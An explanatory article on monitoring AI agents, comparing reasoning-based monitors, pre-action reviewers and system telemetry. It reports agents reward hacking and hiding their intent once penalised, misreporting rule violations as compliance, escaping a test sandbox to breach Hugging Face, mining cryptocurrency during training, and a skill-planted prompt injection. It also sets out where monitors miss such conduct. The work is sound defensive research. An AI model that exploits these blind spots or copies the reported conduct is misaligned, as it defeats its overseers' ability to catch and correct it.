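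When auto mode blocks an action, it sends the agent the alarm, the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. That makes the 0.4% false-alarm rate tolerable, even though an agent that makes 250 calls will be wrongly blocked once on average. A monitor that sends its alarms to people must raise fewer false ones.

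Both products judge an action before it runs. Monitors that read a finished run have more context, but Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interactive Monitoring* that a correct verdict may arrive after the agent has sent the data.

### The failing build with and without the reasoning

Suppose the developer asked only for a working build. When the agent requests `python3 check_registry.py`, a monitor like auto mode's finds the script's text in the earlier call that created it. It contains the path of the credentials file and the address 203.0.113.7. The developer mentioned neither, the address isn't on the trusted list, and the policy forbids this kind of transfer. The monitor should block the command, and it can do so without determining why the agent wrote the script.

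The same monitor would probably block a legitimate version of the script. If 203.0.113.7 were the company's package registry, the agent might have found the address in the project's settings. But the agent would have read those settings through a tool result, which the monitor doesn't receive, so the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up the address or made it up. The developer would have to add the registry to the trusted list.

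A monitor that also reads the chain of thought gets an earlier warning, because the agent's plan to look for a stored key appears there before any code is written. But the chain of thought also includes an innocent reason, that the registry may need a login, and a monitor that accepts this reason might let the script through.

Anthropic found some support for this worry when adding the agent's messages and the tool results made auto mode's monitor worse at catching unauthorized actions. Anthropic suspects the extra text distracted the monitor and gave the agent's version of events more influence over its verdict. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly requested.

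Most of those tests involved agents that went too far while trying to help, so their reasoning contained nothing hostile. The chain of thought should be more useful when the agent recognizes that it is cheating.

### Why written reasoning can be informative

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why a model's reasoning might reveal misconduct, even though the model writes it itself. The model may need to write its reasoning down on hard tasks, and it may do so out of habit on easier ones.

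A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, passes information upward through a fixed series of layers for each word it produces. Information from a later layer can return to an earlier one only through the words the model has already written, which become part of its next input. A long enough chain of consecutive reasoning steps must therefore pass through the text, which the model uses as working memory.

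This argument shows only that the text contains some of the information the model uses. People can usually understand that text today because models learn to write from human language, but further training could make it less like ordinary English. The model might also write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part inside the network.

Developers train reasoning models by rewarding the final result and mostly leave the chain of thought unsupervised. The chain of thought can therefore include things that training has discouraged in the answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

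If a task is easy enough to complete without written reasoning, the monitor depends on the model's habit of thinking out loud, which a change in training, such as a reward for shorter reasoning, could weaken. The theft in the failing build is one such task, since reading a file and sending it to an address takes a few lines of Python. But an agent that planned to copy itself to another company's servers unnoticed would probably have to reason at length. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks are likely to require such reasoning, but acknowledge that not every dangerous action requires much thought.

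### An early test, and what training did to it

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, tested the idea on an OpenAI reasoning model that was learning to solve coding tasks. The model was rewarded when its code passed a set of tests, and it learned ways to pass without solving the task, such as ending the test program before all the tests had run or raising an exception that made the testing software skip the tests.

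GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent, read the runs and looked for cheating. It detected 60% of the cases when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also saw the chain of thought. The agent often stated its plan there in phrases such as "Let's hack," while the resulting code could look like an ordinary change to a complicated project. Because the agent had explained the code in its reasoning, GPT-4o didn't need to understand it as well as the agent did.

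Baker and colleagues then reduced the model's training reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. With a moderate amount of training, the model cheated less and solved more tasks properly. With more training, it still cheated at a significant rate but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so the monitor no longer caught it. Because the penalty depended on what the monitor could see, the model could avoid it by cheating less or by revealing less.

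The 95% figure therefore applies to a model whose reasoning had not been trained to look good. It also covers two ways of cheating that the model used often, which are easier to study than rare and varied misconduct. Baker and colleagues recommended that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if the model behaves less well as a result.

Avoiding rewards or penalties for chains of thought during training is harder than it sounds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that a fraction of the company's training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized them. Anthropic traced the problem to several configuration errors and added technical safeguards to prevent it from recurring.

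### Scores for monitorability

Researchers call the ease with which a monitor can detect a model's behavior from its reasoning *monitorability*. In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, a set of tests for tracking this property across models. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of the tests, sorts them into three types:

- Intervention tests change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change influenced the response.
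- Process tests check whether the reasoning shows the steps needed to solve the task.
- Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict some property of the final answer without seeing it.

The main score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as sensitivity times specificity, which in the terms used here is

detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that flags everything has detection and false-alarm rates of 100%, so it scores 0. One that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. DeAction, with a detection rate of 76.8% and a false-alarm rate of 6.8%, would score about 0.72. The formula gives equal weight to the two kinds of error and ignores the base rate, so a high score doesn't guarantee that most alarms are real.

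Intervention tests also make it hard to tell whether the intervention caused the result. A model that receives a hint and gives the right answer might have given the same answer without the hint, in which case the monitor would be wrong to attribute the answer to it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains that a result counts as caused by the intervention only if it would not have occurred otherwise, and nobody can observe the same run both ways. Researchers therefore compare groups of runs. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), developers sampled 30 responses to each problem with the intervention and 30 without it, and kept only problems on which the effect was clearly above zero. They calculated the score from responses they had not used for this selection, because chance would have exaggerated some of the selected effects.

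Another score corrects for the same problem with arithmetic. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that repeat some of their layers and so might be able to reason for longer without writing. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of runs without a hint and in 80% with it. The hint must account for at least half of the successes. If the monitor attributes 45% of the successes to the hint, the score is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. The score is capped at 1, and a monitor that attributed every success to the hint would reach that maximum because the formula doesn't penalize false alarms, so results on the two scales are not comparable.

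In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model rate whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The method requires no misbehavior or interventions and is easy enough to repeat during development. However, Emmons and colleagues warn that the ratings don't show how a model would behave if it tried to evade a monitor.

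Guan and colleagues found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. When a task allows it, developers can therefore use a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. This gives similar ability and better monitorability, but uses more computation in total. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not noticeably reduce monitorability.

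Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor did better when it spent more time reasoning, and that it gained more from the extra time when it could read the agent's chain of thought. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that more powerful models were better at recognizing risk and working out what the user intended.

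Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports mixed results from letting a monitor reason before its verdict. The detection rate rose from 70% to 93% on one benchmark of agents that completed a harmful side task on Linux machines, but fell from 90% to 87% on another with only 20 hard cases. In the same document, a monitor that read only the agent's reasoning flagged 96% of a set of stealthy harmful runs. It flagged 97% after researchers removed direct discussion of the hidden goal from the reasoning, so it evidently didn't depend on open admissions like "Let's hack."

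These findings may not last. According to Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that this kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable because advanced models can manipulate their reasoning or finish tasks without leaving a useful trace of it.

### Monitoring in use at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies also monitor the agents their own employees use. Unlike auto mode and Auto-review, these internal programs read the agent's full reasoning, mostly after the agent has acted.

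| Monitor | Reads hidden reasoning? | When | Coverage | Who acts on an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal coding agents | yes | after the action | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | staff, within 30 minutes in more severe cases |
| Anthropic, internal agents | yes | after the action | most prompts from common agent software | researchers, about 50 runs a week |
| Codex Auto-review | no | before the action | requests to leave the sandbox | the agent, then the user |
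| Claude Code auto mode | no | before the action | shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | the agent, then the user |

According to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a summary by one of the program's builders, OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its internal coding agents. The monitor reads everything the agent saw and did, and it has caught agents encoding commands to get past monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet. The program does not cover 0.1% of agent activity, mainly from custom or local setups. Because a model might overlook misconduct by copies of itself, OpenAI also has other models, including older ones, read each run.

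SecurityBrief reports that over five months, the program covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. That is less than one run in ten thousand, and many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own. This is reassuring, but it is an undemanding test and doesn't provide a detection rate, since employees report only what they notice.

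As of April 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 for two monitors. The first read only what the agent had written, including its reasoning, and covered all output with extended reasoning from the most common agent software. The second also read the prompts and covered a 25% sample of exchanges with consequential tool calls, plus everything the first monitor flagged. An agent's run contains many such exchanges, so the sample reached most prompts from that software at least once. By August, Anthropic had moved the second monitor to Opus 4.8 and kept the sampling rates, according to a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

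Each monitor flagged about 1% of internal traffic, far too much for people to read. A second stage therefore discards 95% of the broader monitor's flags and summarizes the most worrying of the rest for researchers. To test this stage, Anthropic inserted five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise, in which staff had acted out misconduct, into a day of ordinary traffic, and four reached the researchers. In two real cases, an agent inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage prioritizes signs of more serious danger. Researchers may therefore see a smaller share of incidents than the monitor detects.

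The April program didn't cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations. Separate monitors covered the training, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterward. In August 2026, after its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most other internal agent use. It also added a classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

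Auto-review covers a much smaller part of what an agent does. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. The reviewer examined the other 720 and refused 7. In 4 of those, the agent found a safer way to continue, and in 3 it stopped to ask the user. On synthetic cases, Trębacz and colleagues measured detection rates of 90.3% for actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% for several kinds of prompt injection.

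In a sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer agreed 99.1% of the time. The remaining 0.9% may include correct objections, because users approve many things without looking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Even so, human approval is too unreliable to serve as the correct answer when scoring a monitor.

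Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the cost of its internal monitoring. Anthropic says auto mode uses a small number of extra tokens (the word fragments that models process) per tool call, and it stopped charging most subscribers for them in August 2026. OpenAI has several models read nearly every run in full, which must cost considerably more.

### Errors that need no evasion

Monitors also miss harmful behavior that the agent makes no attempt to hide, and the length of the transcript alone can cause this. Anthropic lengthened its 20 hard cases by surrounding the harmful part of each with harmless text from other runs.

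| Harmless text added | Detection rate, immediate verdict | Detection rate, monitor reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 87% |
| 200,000 tokens before | 68% | 63% |
| 200,000 tokens before and 200,000 after | 5% | 32% |

The last row exaggerates the problem for Anthropic, which runs its monitor many times during a long transcript, so a harmful action is often near the end of what the monitor reads. A company that checked a long run only once, at the end, would be closer to the last row. The effect also depends on the test cases. On a different internal set, the monitor that reasons first detected 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 tokens of harmless text in front.

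Monitors can also make errors because they lack context. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's monitor identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions to fix this, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

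It is easier to give a monitor facts about the agent's environment. After a red-teaming pilot, Anthropic gave the monitor more information, including whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. An upload that may be routine for a private repository would leak the code if the repository were public.

Context also disappears when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its task where a user's message would normally be, so a monitor that reads only the second agent's transcript will treat the task as authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the user's original request is still visible, and reviews the second agent's actions before that agent returns its results.

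An agent's reasoning may be absent or too brief to help a monitor. An agent may do something simple without writing about it, and a company that uses Codex gets only summaries of the reasoning. Monitors can also misread the reasoning they do get. Anthropic's monitor detected only 72% of synthetic chains of thought about high-stakes misconduct. In some of those it missed, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it, which Anthropic would still have wanted to know about.

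The monitor can also miss what scripts that came with the project do, because the transcript may never contain their text. The exception for packages that a project already lists has a similar weakness, since installing a package can run code that neither the agent nor the monitor has read.

A sandbox can make some of this activity visible again. Under Codex's default settings, programs inside the sandbox have no network access, so `check_registry.py` would fail to reach 203.0.113.7 whether the agent had written it or found it in the project. If the agent then asked for permission to connect, OpenAI's reviewer would see the request and the address. But if the developer had already allowed network access, the script would run without review.

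## Which misbehaviors each kind of monitor can and cannot see

A monitor can distinguish bad behavior from harmless behavior only to the extent that the two differ in the data it observes. A monitor that reads only the transcript will miss a theft by a script whose text never appears there, even if the monitor uses a better language model. Similarly, no statistical method applied to telemetry can distinguish an honest login from a theft if both leave the same records.

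### A limit on every detector

Suppose a detector receives one record per run, such as a list of contacted addresses or a full transcript. Harmless runs and bad runs each have a probability distribution over possible records. The *total variation distance* between these distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of records. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no record can come from both kinds of run.

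A detector raises an alarm on some set of records, so its detection and false-alarm rates are the probabilities that bad and harmless runs give to that set. The gap between the two rates can't be larger than the largest gap for any set, so

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

In a made-up example, telemetry counts the unfamiliar addresses that each software build contacts.

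| Unfamiliar addresses | Harmless builds | Builds with a theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% |
| One | 25% | 35% |
| Two or more | 5% | 25% |

A rule that flags every build that contacts at least one unfamiliar address catches 60% of the thefts and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless builds. No other rule has a larger gap between these two rates, so the distance is 0.3. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024), a mathematics paper, states the same fact in terms of errors: the smallest possible sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the distance. Here that sum is 40% plus 30%, or 0.7.

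Operators usually want far fewer false alarms, and the limit can then be well above what any detector can achieve. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the limit on the detection rate is 31%, but the best possible detector using this record reaches only 5%. It does so by flagging a random fifth of the builds with two or more unfamiliar addresses.

More observations of the same kind can increase the distance. With the success rates that Jung and colleagues assumed for port scans (80% for harmless hosts and 20% for scanners), the distance is 0.6 after one connection attempt and 0.96 after ten. When an agent steals something once and succeeds, the monitor doesn't get these repeated observations.

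Adding new kinds of observation can also help a monitor. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied programs that AI agents had written to play games and do other tasks, along with checks meant to detect changes. They altered the environment so that the programs failed. In the arcade game Seaquest, the checks written by Codex missed 52% of the failures. When randomly chosen statistics of the recorded variables were added to the checks and the programs were left unchanged, misses fell from 51% with one added statistic to 3.6% with 32. These failures were not misconduct, but monitors also miss misconduct when they don't measure what it changes.

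A monitor that observes more may still be unusable. When Cao and colleagues asked for a monitor with broad coverage, it missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.75% of episodes in which nothing had changed. The limit also does not account for how hard a record is to interpret. A transcript may contain a flaw that an ideal reader would find but the available model would miss.

### Misbehaviors sorted by the evidence they leave

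The table assumes ordinary telemetry (system calls, network flows and resource counters) and a transcript that includes the agent's reasoning.

| Misbehavior | In telemetry | In the transcript | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning a network | Usually visible | Visible if the commands show it | Many connection attempts fail |
| Unexpected outbound connection | Visible, given a list of expected addresses | Hidden if a script makes it | System calls and flow records include the address |
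| Privilege escalation | Usually visible | Visible if the agent requests it openly | Gaining rights takes particular system calls |
| Diverted computing | Usually visible | Hidden if a script starts it | Mining or training keeps processors busy for a long time |
| False report | Not visible by itself | Visible if the transcript also contains the facts | True and false sentences take the same system calls |
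| Tampered tests | Shows the edit but not its effect | Usually readable in the code change | Honest work changes tests too |
| Subtly wrong code | Not visible | Depends on the reader's skill | Saving flawed code looks like saving good code |
| Misuse of granted access | Rarely stands out | Visible if the monitor knows the rule | The account and the operation are both legitimate |
| Harm in a child process | Visible if it touches files or the network | Often hidden | The transcript has only the starting command and its output |
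| Harm after the run | Visible if recording continues | At most the preparation | The transcript ends with the final answer |
| Flaw with an unstated purpose | Not visible | Can look like a mistake | Intent and accident can produce the same text |

Outbound traffic and transcripts are also useful to people outside the company that runs the agent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a report on detecting a loss of control over AI from public evidence, lists user-shared transcripts and network traffic to AI providers among the three traces to monitor first.

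### Actions below the level of a tool call

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of harm that a transcript hides. An agent checks a bibliography using a skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts for one type of task. Somebody has added an instruction to run `sync_cache.sh` before reporting. The transcript shows one command that finished without an error. The system calls show the program `curl` opening the user's private login key and then connecting to an outside server.

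AgentSpy checks system calls against fixed rules that forbid reading secrets, changing files outside the agent's workspace, gaining privileges, running programs from untrusted locations, and contacting unlisted servers. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs with a malicious instruction, and the rules caught 14 of those attacks. They raised no alarms in the 32 runs without harmful behavior, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%.

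All four misses involved the same backdoor. A script added an attacker-controlled address to the project's settings for Git, the program that stores and shares versions of code. The change stayed inside the workspace and used no network, so it broke no rule. The harm would come later, when someone sent the project's code to that address. By then the transcript would have ended, so a detector would need to connect that event to the earlier run, as AgentLoupe does for delayed execution. A semantic monitor that read the script during the run might detect the new address, but it would also need evidence that the project had no use for it.

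Telemetry can also expose some cheating that produces a correct result. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent passed every test in all three runs. In six of them, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent had read the files used for grading. In two, it had run the reference solution instead of working out the answer.

If a benchmark's rules put its grading files off-limits, opening one is suspicious in itself. In an ordinary project, an agent has to read the tests and often has good reason to change them, so a monitor has to judge whether the new test still checks what the old one did. Reading the agent's reasoning can help, as it did in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

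### Harm through permitted actions

Many agents keep their memory, instructions and settings in files they are allowed to edit. A hijacked agent can corrupt these files using the same account and operations it uses for legitimate updates. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on 55 such attacks and 60 harmless runs.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Gap |
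|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Changed files | 52 of 55 (95%) | 32 of 60 (53%) | 41 points |
| Falco | Activity that matches a rule | 43 of 55 (78%) | 21 of 60 (35%) | 43 points |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of six system calls | 55 of 55 (100%) | 58 of 60 (97%) | 3 points |

AIDE flagged all 32 harmless runs in which the agent updated its own files, so it detected changes more than attacks. STIDE, a version of the sequence list from the 1990s, flagged nearly everything. In a separate comparison of 21 attacks with 21 matching harmless runs, Chen and colleagues could identify the changed file and trace the change to the agent in all 42 runs, so better records of who did what would not have distinguished the attacks from the harmless runs.

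Company rules create a similar problem, because an agent can break them using tools it has permission to use. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) placed agents in simulated organizations and gave them tasks they could complete only by breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need two signatures but have only one. The rule appeared in an internal document, and the agent's tools showed that it applied. Across 12 models, agents broke such rules in 32.2% of runs, and in 43.6% when the harness pressed them to keep working until the task was done.

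The benchmark detects violations with a program that checks tool logs and the final state of the system. This works because the benchmark's designers specified in advance which payment or file the agent had to leave alone. A company would rarely have such a specification for every task, and without one, the program couldn't distinguish an improper payment from a proper one.

A semantic monitor could often find the rule an agent broke in the transcript. In 98.3% of cases where agents broke a document's rule under pressure to finish, the rule had appeared in a tool result before they first used a work tool. In a sample of 98 of these violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning 87 times. But a monitor that receives neither tool results nor the agent's prose, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, would need the rule in its own instructions.

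An agent's own report is a poor substitute for such a monitor. A language model examined 178 violations and found that in 60 of them, the agent's final report falsely stated that it had complied. The sample contained only tasks on which the agent stopped without the added pressure but broke the rule under it, so the share may differ for violations in general. In another case, an agent submitted a regulatory filing with a note falsely stating that the chief financial officer had approved it by email. The tool accepted the note, so its log would contain what looked like an approval.

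### Fixed rules for tool-call logs

A program can check tool-call logs against rules without interpreting the agent's language. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) designed such rules in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, for a scheme in which an agent's provider deposits money and compensates users when the agent breaks a promise. For example, the agent might promise to email only the people on a list. The program decides claims from the recorded tool calls, their arguments and results, and any approvals.

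| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Flagged with existing records | Flagged with richer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: planted instructions | 427 | 93% | not retested |
| τ³-bench: customer-service rules | 274 | 18% | 60% |
| ClawsBench: office tasks | 8 | 38% | 38% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The last row includes AgentDojo's original results in both columns. The overall false-alarm rate was 6.7% with the existing records and 7.4% with the richer ones.

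The difference between AgentDojo and τ³-bench matters more than the average. AgentDojo's attacks typically send money or data to the wrong recipient, and the recipient is a separate field in the tool call. Many of τ³-bench's customer-service rules depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to a change. Hua and colleagues gave the agent a tool that recorded the customer's approval of each exact action, and rules that used this record flagged 136 of the violating runs.

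Detecting other violations still required understanding the conversation. Catching 81 of the missed runs would have meant determining whether the agent had made up something it told the customer or had gotten it from the customer or a tool. The rules also raised 15 false alarms because they couldn't interpret ordinary messages in which the user had named a recipient.

Hua and colleagues also considered how the rules would have handled nine reported incidents. A rule can require approval for an exact shell command, but it can't determine what the command will do. An agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, deleted a user's home folder because its command referred to the wrong location. The rules would also miss a tunnel or GPU use started inside a shell command, as could have happened with Alibaba's ROME agent. A list of allowed addresses would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from exchanging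 messages through a package repository they had permission to use. No rule of this kind could determine whether an agent's published article about a software maintainer was defamatory.

System-call and resource monitoring would cover the shell commands and the GPU use, but it would do little to detect a problem with the article, because that requires reading the text.

### Harms that can escape both

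Suppose an agent writes a web application and leaves out the check that prevents one customer from opening another's records. The code passes its tests because none of them covers this case. The agent doesn't mention the omission in its reasoning or report. The telemetry shows the agent editing a file and running tests.

A careful reviewer might still find the flaw, since code with the check differs from code without it. It is harder to tell whether the agent left the check out on purpose, because honest agents also omit such checks by accident. If deliberate and accidental omissions produce the same code and the same reasoning, the distance between them is 0, and no monitor of those records can tell them apart better than chance.

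Repeated omissions could provide more evidence. If an agent left out access checks far more often in sensitive projects than in others, coincidence would be a less plausible explanation. But reviewers would first have to find the individual flaws, and a single flaw in the right place can cause harm.

### When a claim and a deed are informative only together

A monitor can sometimes identify a bad agent with certainty by comparing two records, even when neither record helps on its own. Suppose an agent either publishes a company announcement or leaves it as a draft, then reports which it did. Harmless agents always report truthfully and bad agents always lie, but both kinds publish half the time and claim to have published half the time.

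| Claim | Deed | Harmless agents | Bad agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Published | 50% | 0% |
| Draft | Draft | 50% | 0% |
| Published | Draft | 0% | 50% |
| Draft | Published | 0% | 50% |

A monitor that reads only the agents' claims finds "published" half the time for both bad and harmless agents, so the distance between the two groups is 0. The distance is also 0 for a monitor that records only their actions. For a monitor that sees both, the distance is 1, and flagging every mismatch between claim and action catches all the bad agents and none of the harmless ones.

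Real agents are less consistent. If harmless agents misreported by accident in 5% of runs and bad agents lied in 60%, the distance for the pair would be 0.55. Flagging mismatches would catch 60% of the bad agents' runs and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless agents' runs. Each record alone would still be useless if both claims and both actions remained equally common in each group.

Neither monitor in this example would raise an alarm, so some process has to compare the records without waiting for one. Lee and colleagues observed a case where this comparison would have worked. An agent published a status update without the required approval, notifying 6,412 email subscribers, and then reported that the update was still a draft. The publishing tool's log directly contradicts that report.

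The failing build is less clear-cut. The agent's closing message is true but leaves out the connection to 203.0.113.7. A monitor could look for actions that the report doesn't mention, but honest reports also leave out most of what an agent does. An omission is therefore weaker evidence than a contradiction, unless an honest agent would be expected to disclose the missing action.

### Comparison with insider threats

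Companies have long faced a similar problem with employees who misuse their access. The US Secret Service (2004) and the CERT Coordination Center, a computer security organization, examined 23 incidents in banking and finance involving 26 insiders. The insiders used simple, legitimate commands in 87% of the cases. CU Times' *Greed Most Common Reason for Insider Crimes in Financial Services* (2004) reports that customers or employees outside the security staff discovered 61% of the incidents. An agent working alone overnight has no colleagues who might notice odd behavior.

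Detection is possible when a system has enough information about the insider's job. *ELICIT* (Maloof and Stephens, 2007) used records of how employees handled information, together with facts about their context, to look for those who retrieved information outside the scope of their duties. It had a detection rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. Rates that far apart would have been impossible if the insiders' records had closely resembled everyone else's. Even so, it flagged 23 of 1,548 users a day, about as many as the false-alarm rate alone would produce.

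Much of the later research uses the CERT insider threat dataset, which simulates employees' logins, email, web use and file access. In one subset, 966 of 76,622 daily user records were malicious. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reduced false alarms on that subset from 79.72 to 6.32 a day. Another method in its comparison raised only 0.42 a day but detected almost no malicious users, so a low number of false alarms doesn't by itself show that a method works.

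Combining records helps with insiders as well. In *Multi-domain information fusion for insider threat detection*, Eldardiry, Bart and colleagues (2013) used several kinds of work data to look for insiders who try to blend in. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large technology company. Linking the same warning signs across related people, devices and programs raised detection of multi-system attacks from 62% to 81%, with no more than ten false alarms a day. The simulation recorded every system and correctly linked identities across them, which favors this method.

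The CERT results provide little evidence about semantic monitoring. *Chimera* (2025) notes that the logs lack meaningful content, and *OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds that the dataset contains no chat threads or descriptions of code changes. An agent's transcript provides much of this material, sometimes including the rule that the agent is about to break. But telemetry may be less useful for agents than for employees. An employee's duties usually change slowly, so a detector has time to learn which files are relevant, while an agent's can change with each request.

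## What raised the alarm in the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026

In most of the well-documented agent incidents of 2025 and 2026, the first automated alert came from telemetry. That was the case at Alibaba, OpenAI, Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models and datasets) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic got no alert and found its most serious incidents by searching old transcripts.

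Semantic monitors had little chance to raise the alarm first. The incidents happened during training and cybersecurity tests, but the monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly covered agents that employees used for their own work.

### Firewall alerts at Alibaba

Alibaba trained its coding agent ROME partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. During this training, the agent opened a remote-access tunnel to an outside address and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, states that no task called for either action.

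The first signal was a burst of alerts early one morning from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which had flagged attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers took this for an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network or an outside intruder. That was reasonable, because a firewall can record which server sent the traffic but not whether an intruder or an agent was behind it.

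The alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs of those episodes contained the tool calls that had led to the traffic. *Let It Flow* gives no dates for these events, so the length of the delay is unknown.

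A semantic monitor that read the tool calls during training would have had a good chance of finding the cause immediately. Resource counters would have been less useful than they usually are for detecting cryptocurrency mining, because the GPUs in a training cluster are already busy.

### Four warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions. From inside the environment they could reach Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages. They used it to get to the internet and as a message board for sharing requests, credentials and results.

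OpenAI's technical report on the incident mentions four occasions on which people at the company learned that something was wrong.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool detected a port sweep | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
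| July 5 | A monitoring system raised an alert after Artifactory went down | Staff found a break-in, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Staff began stopping the tests after five and a half hours |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, and OpenAI's account mentions no internal alert on those days.

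The port-sweep alert came one day after agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The staff who investigated it correctly concluded that ExploitGym agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a port sweep may have looked like part of the test.

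Anthropic found that its reviewers had also dismissed some correct automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer.

The July 5 alert was partly luck. The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4, and staff who went to repair it found an unauthorized account and programs that the agents had installed. If the agents had been less active, the service would have stayed up and nobody would have looked. Staff took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to the developer.

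This response addressed a software flaw but not the agents' search for flaws. On July 8, a day after testing resumed, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board, this time by writing messages as folder names. Artifactory's request logs presumably contained those names. If so, the telemetry included the agents' conversation word for word, but a detector that only counted requests would have registered it as many new folders.

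On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitor, so taking hours to act on one alert can put later alerts at risk.

An attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, separate from the Hugging Face breach, set off this alert. OpenAI connected the two only on July 20, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. That was nine days after the first intrusion at Hugging Face.

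### The same attack seen from Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so detection took at most five days. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security telemetry, and the system connected several signals that together revealed the intrusion.

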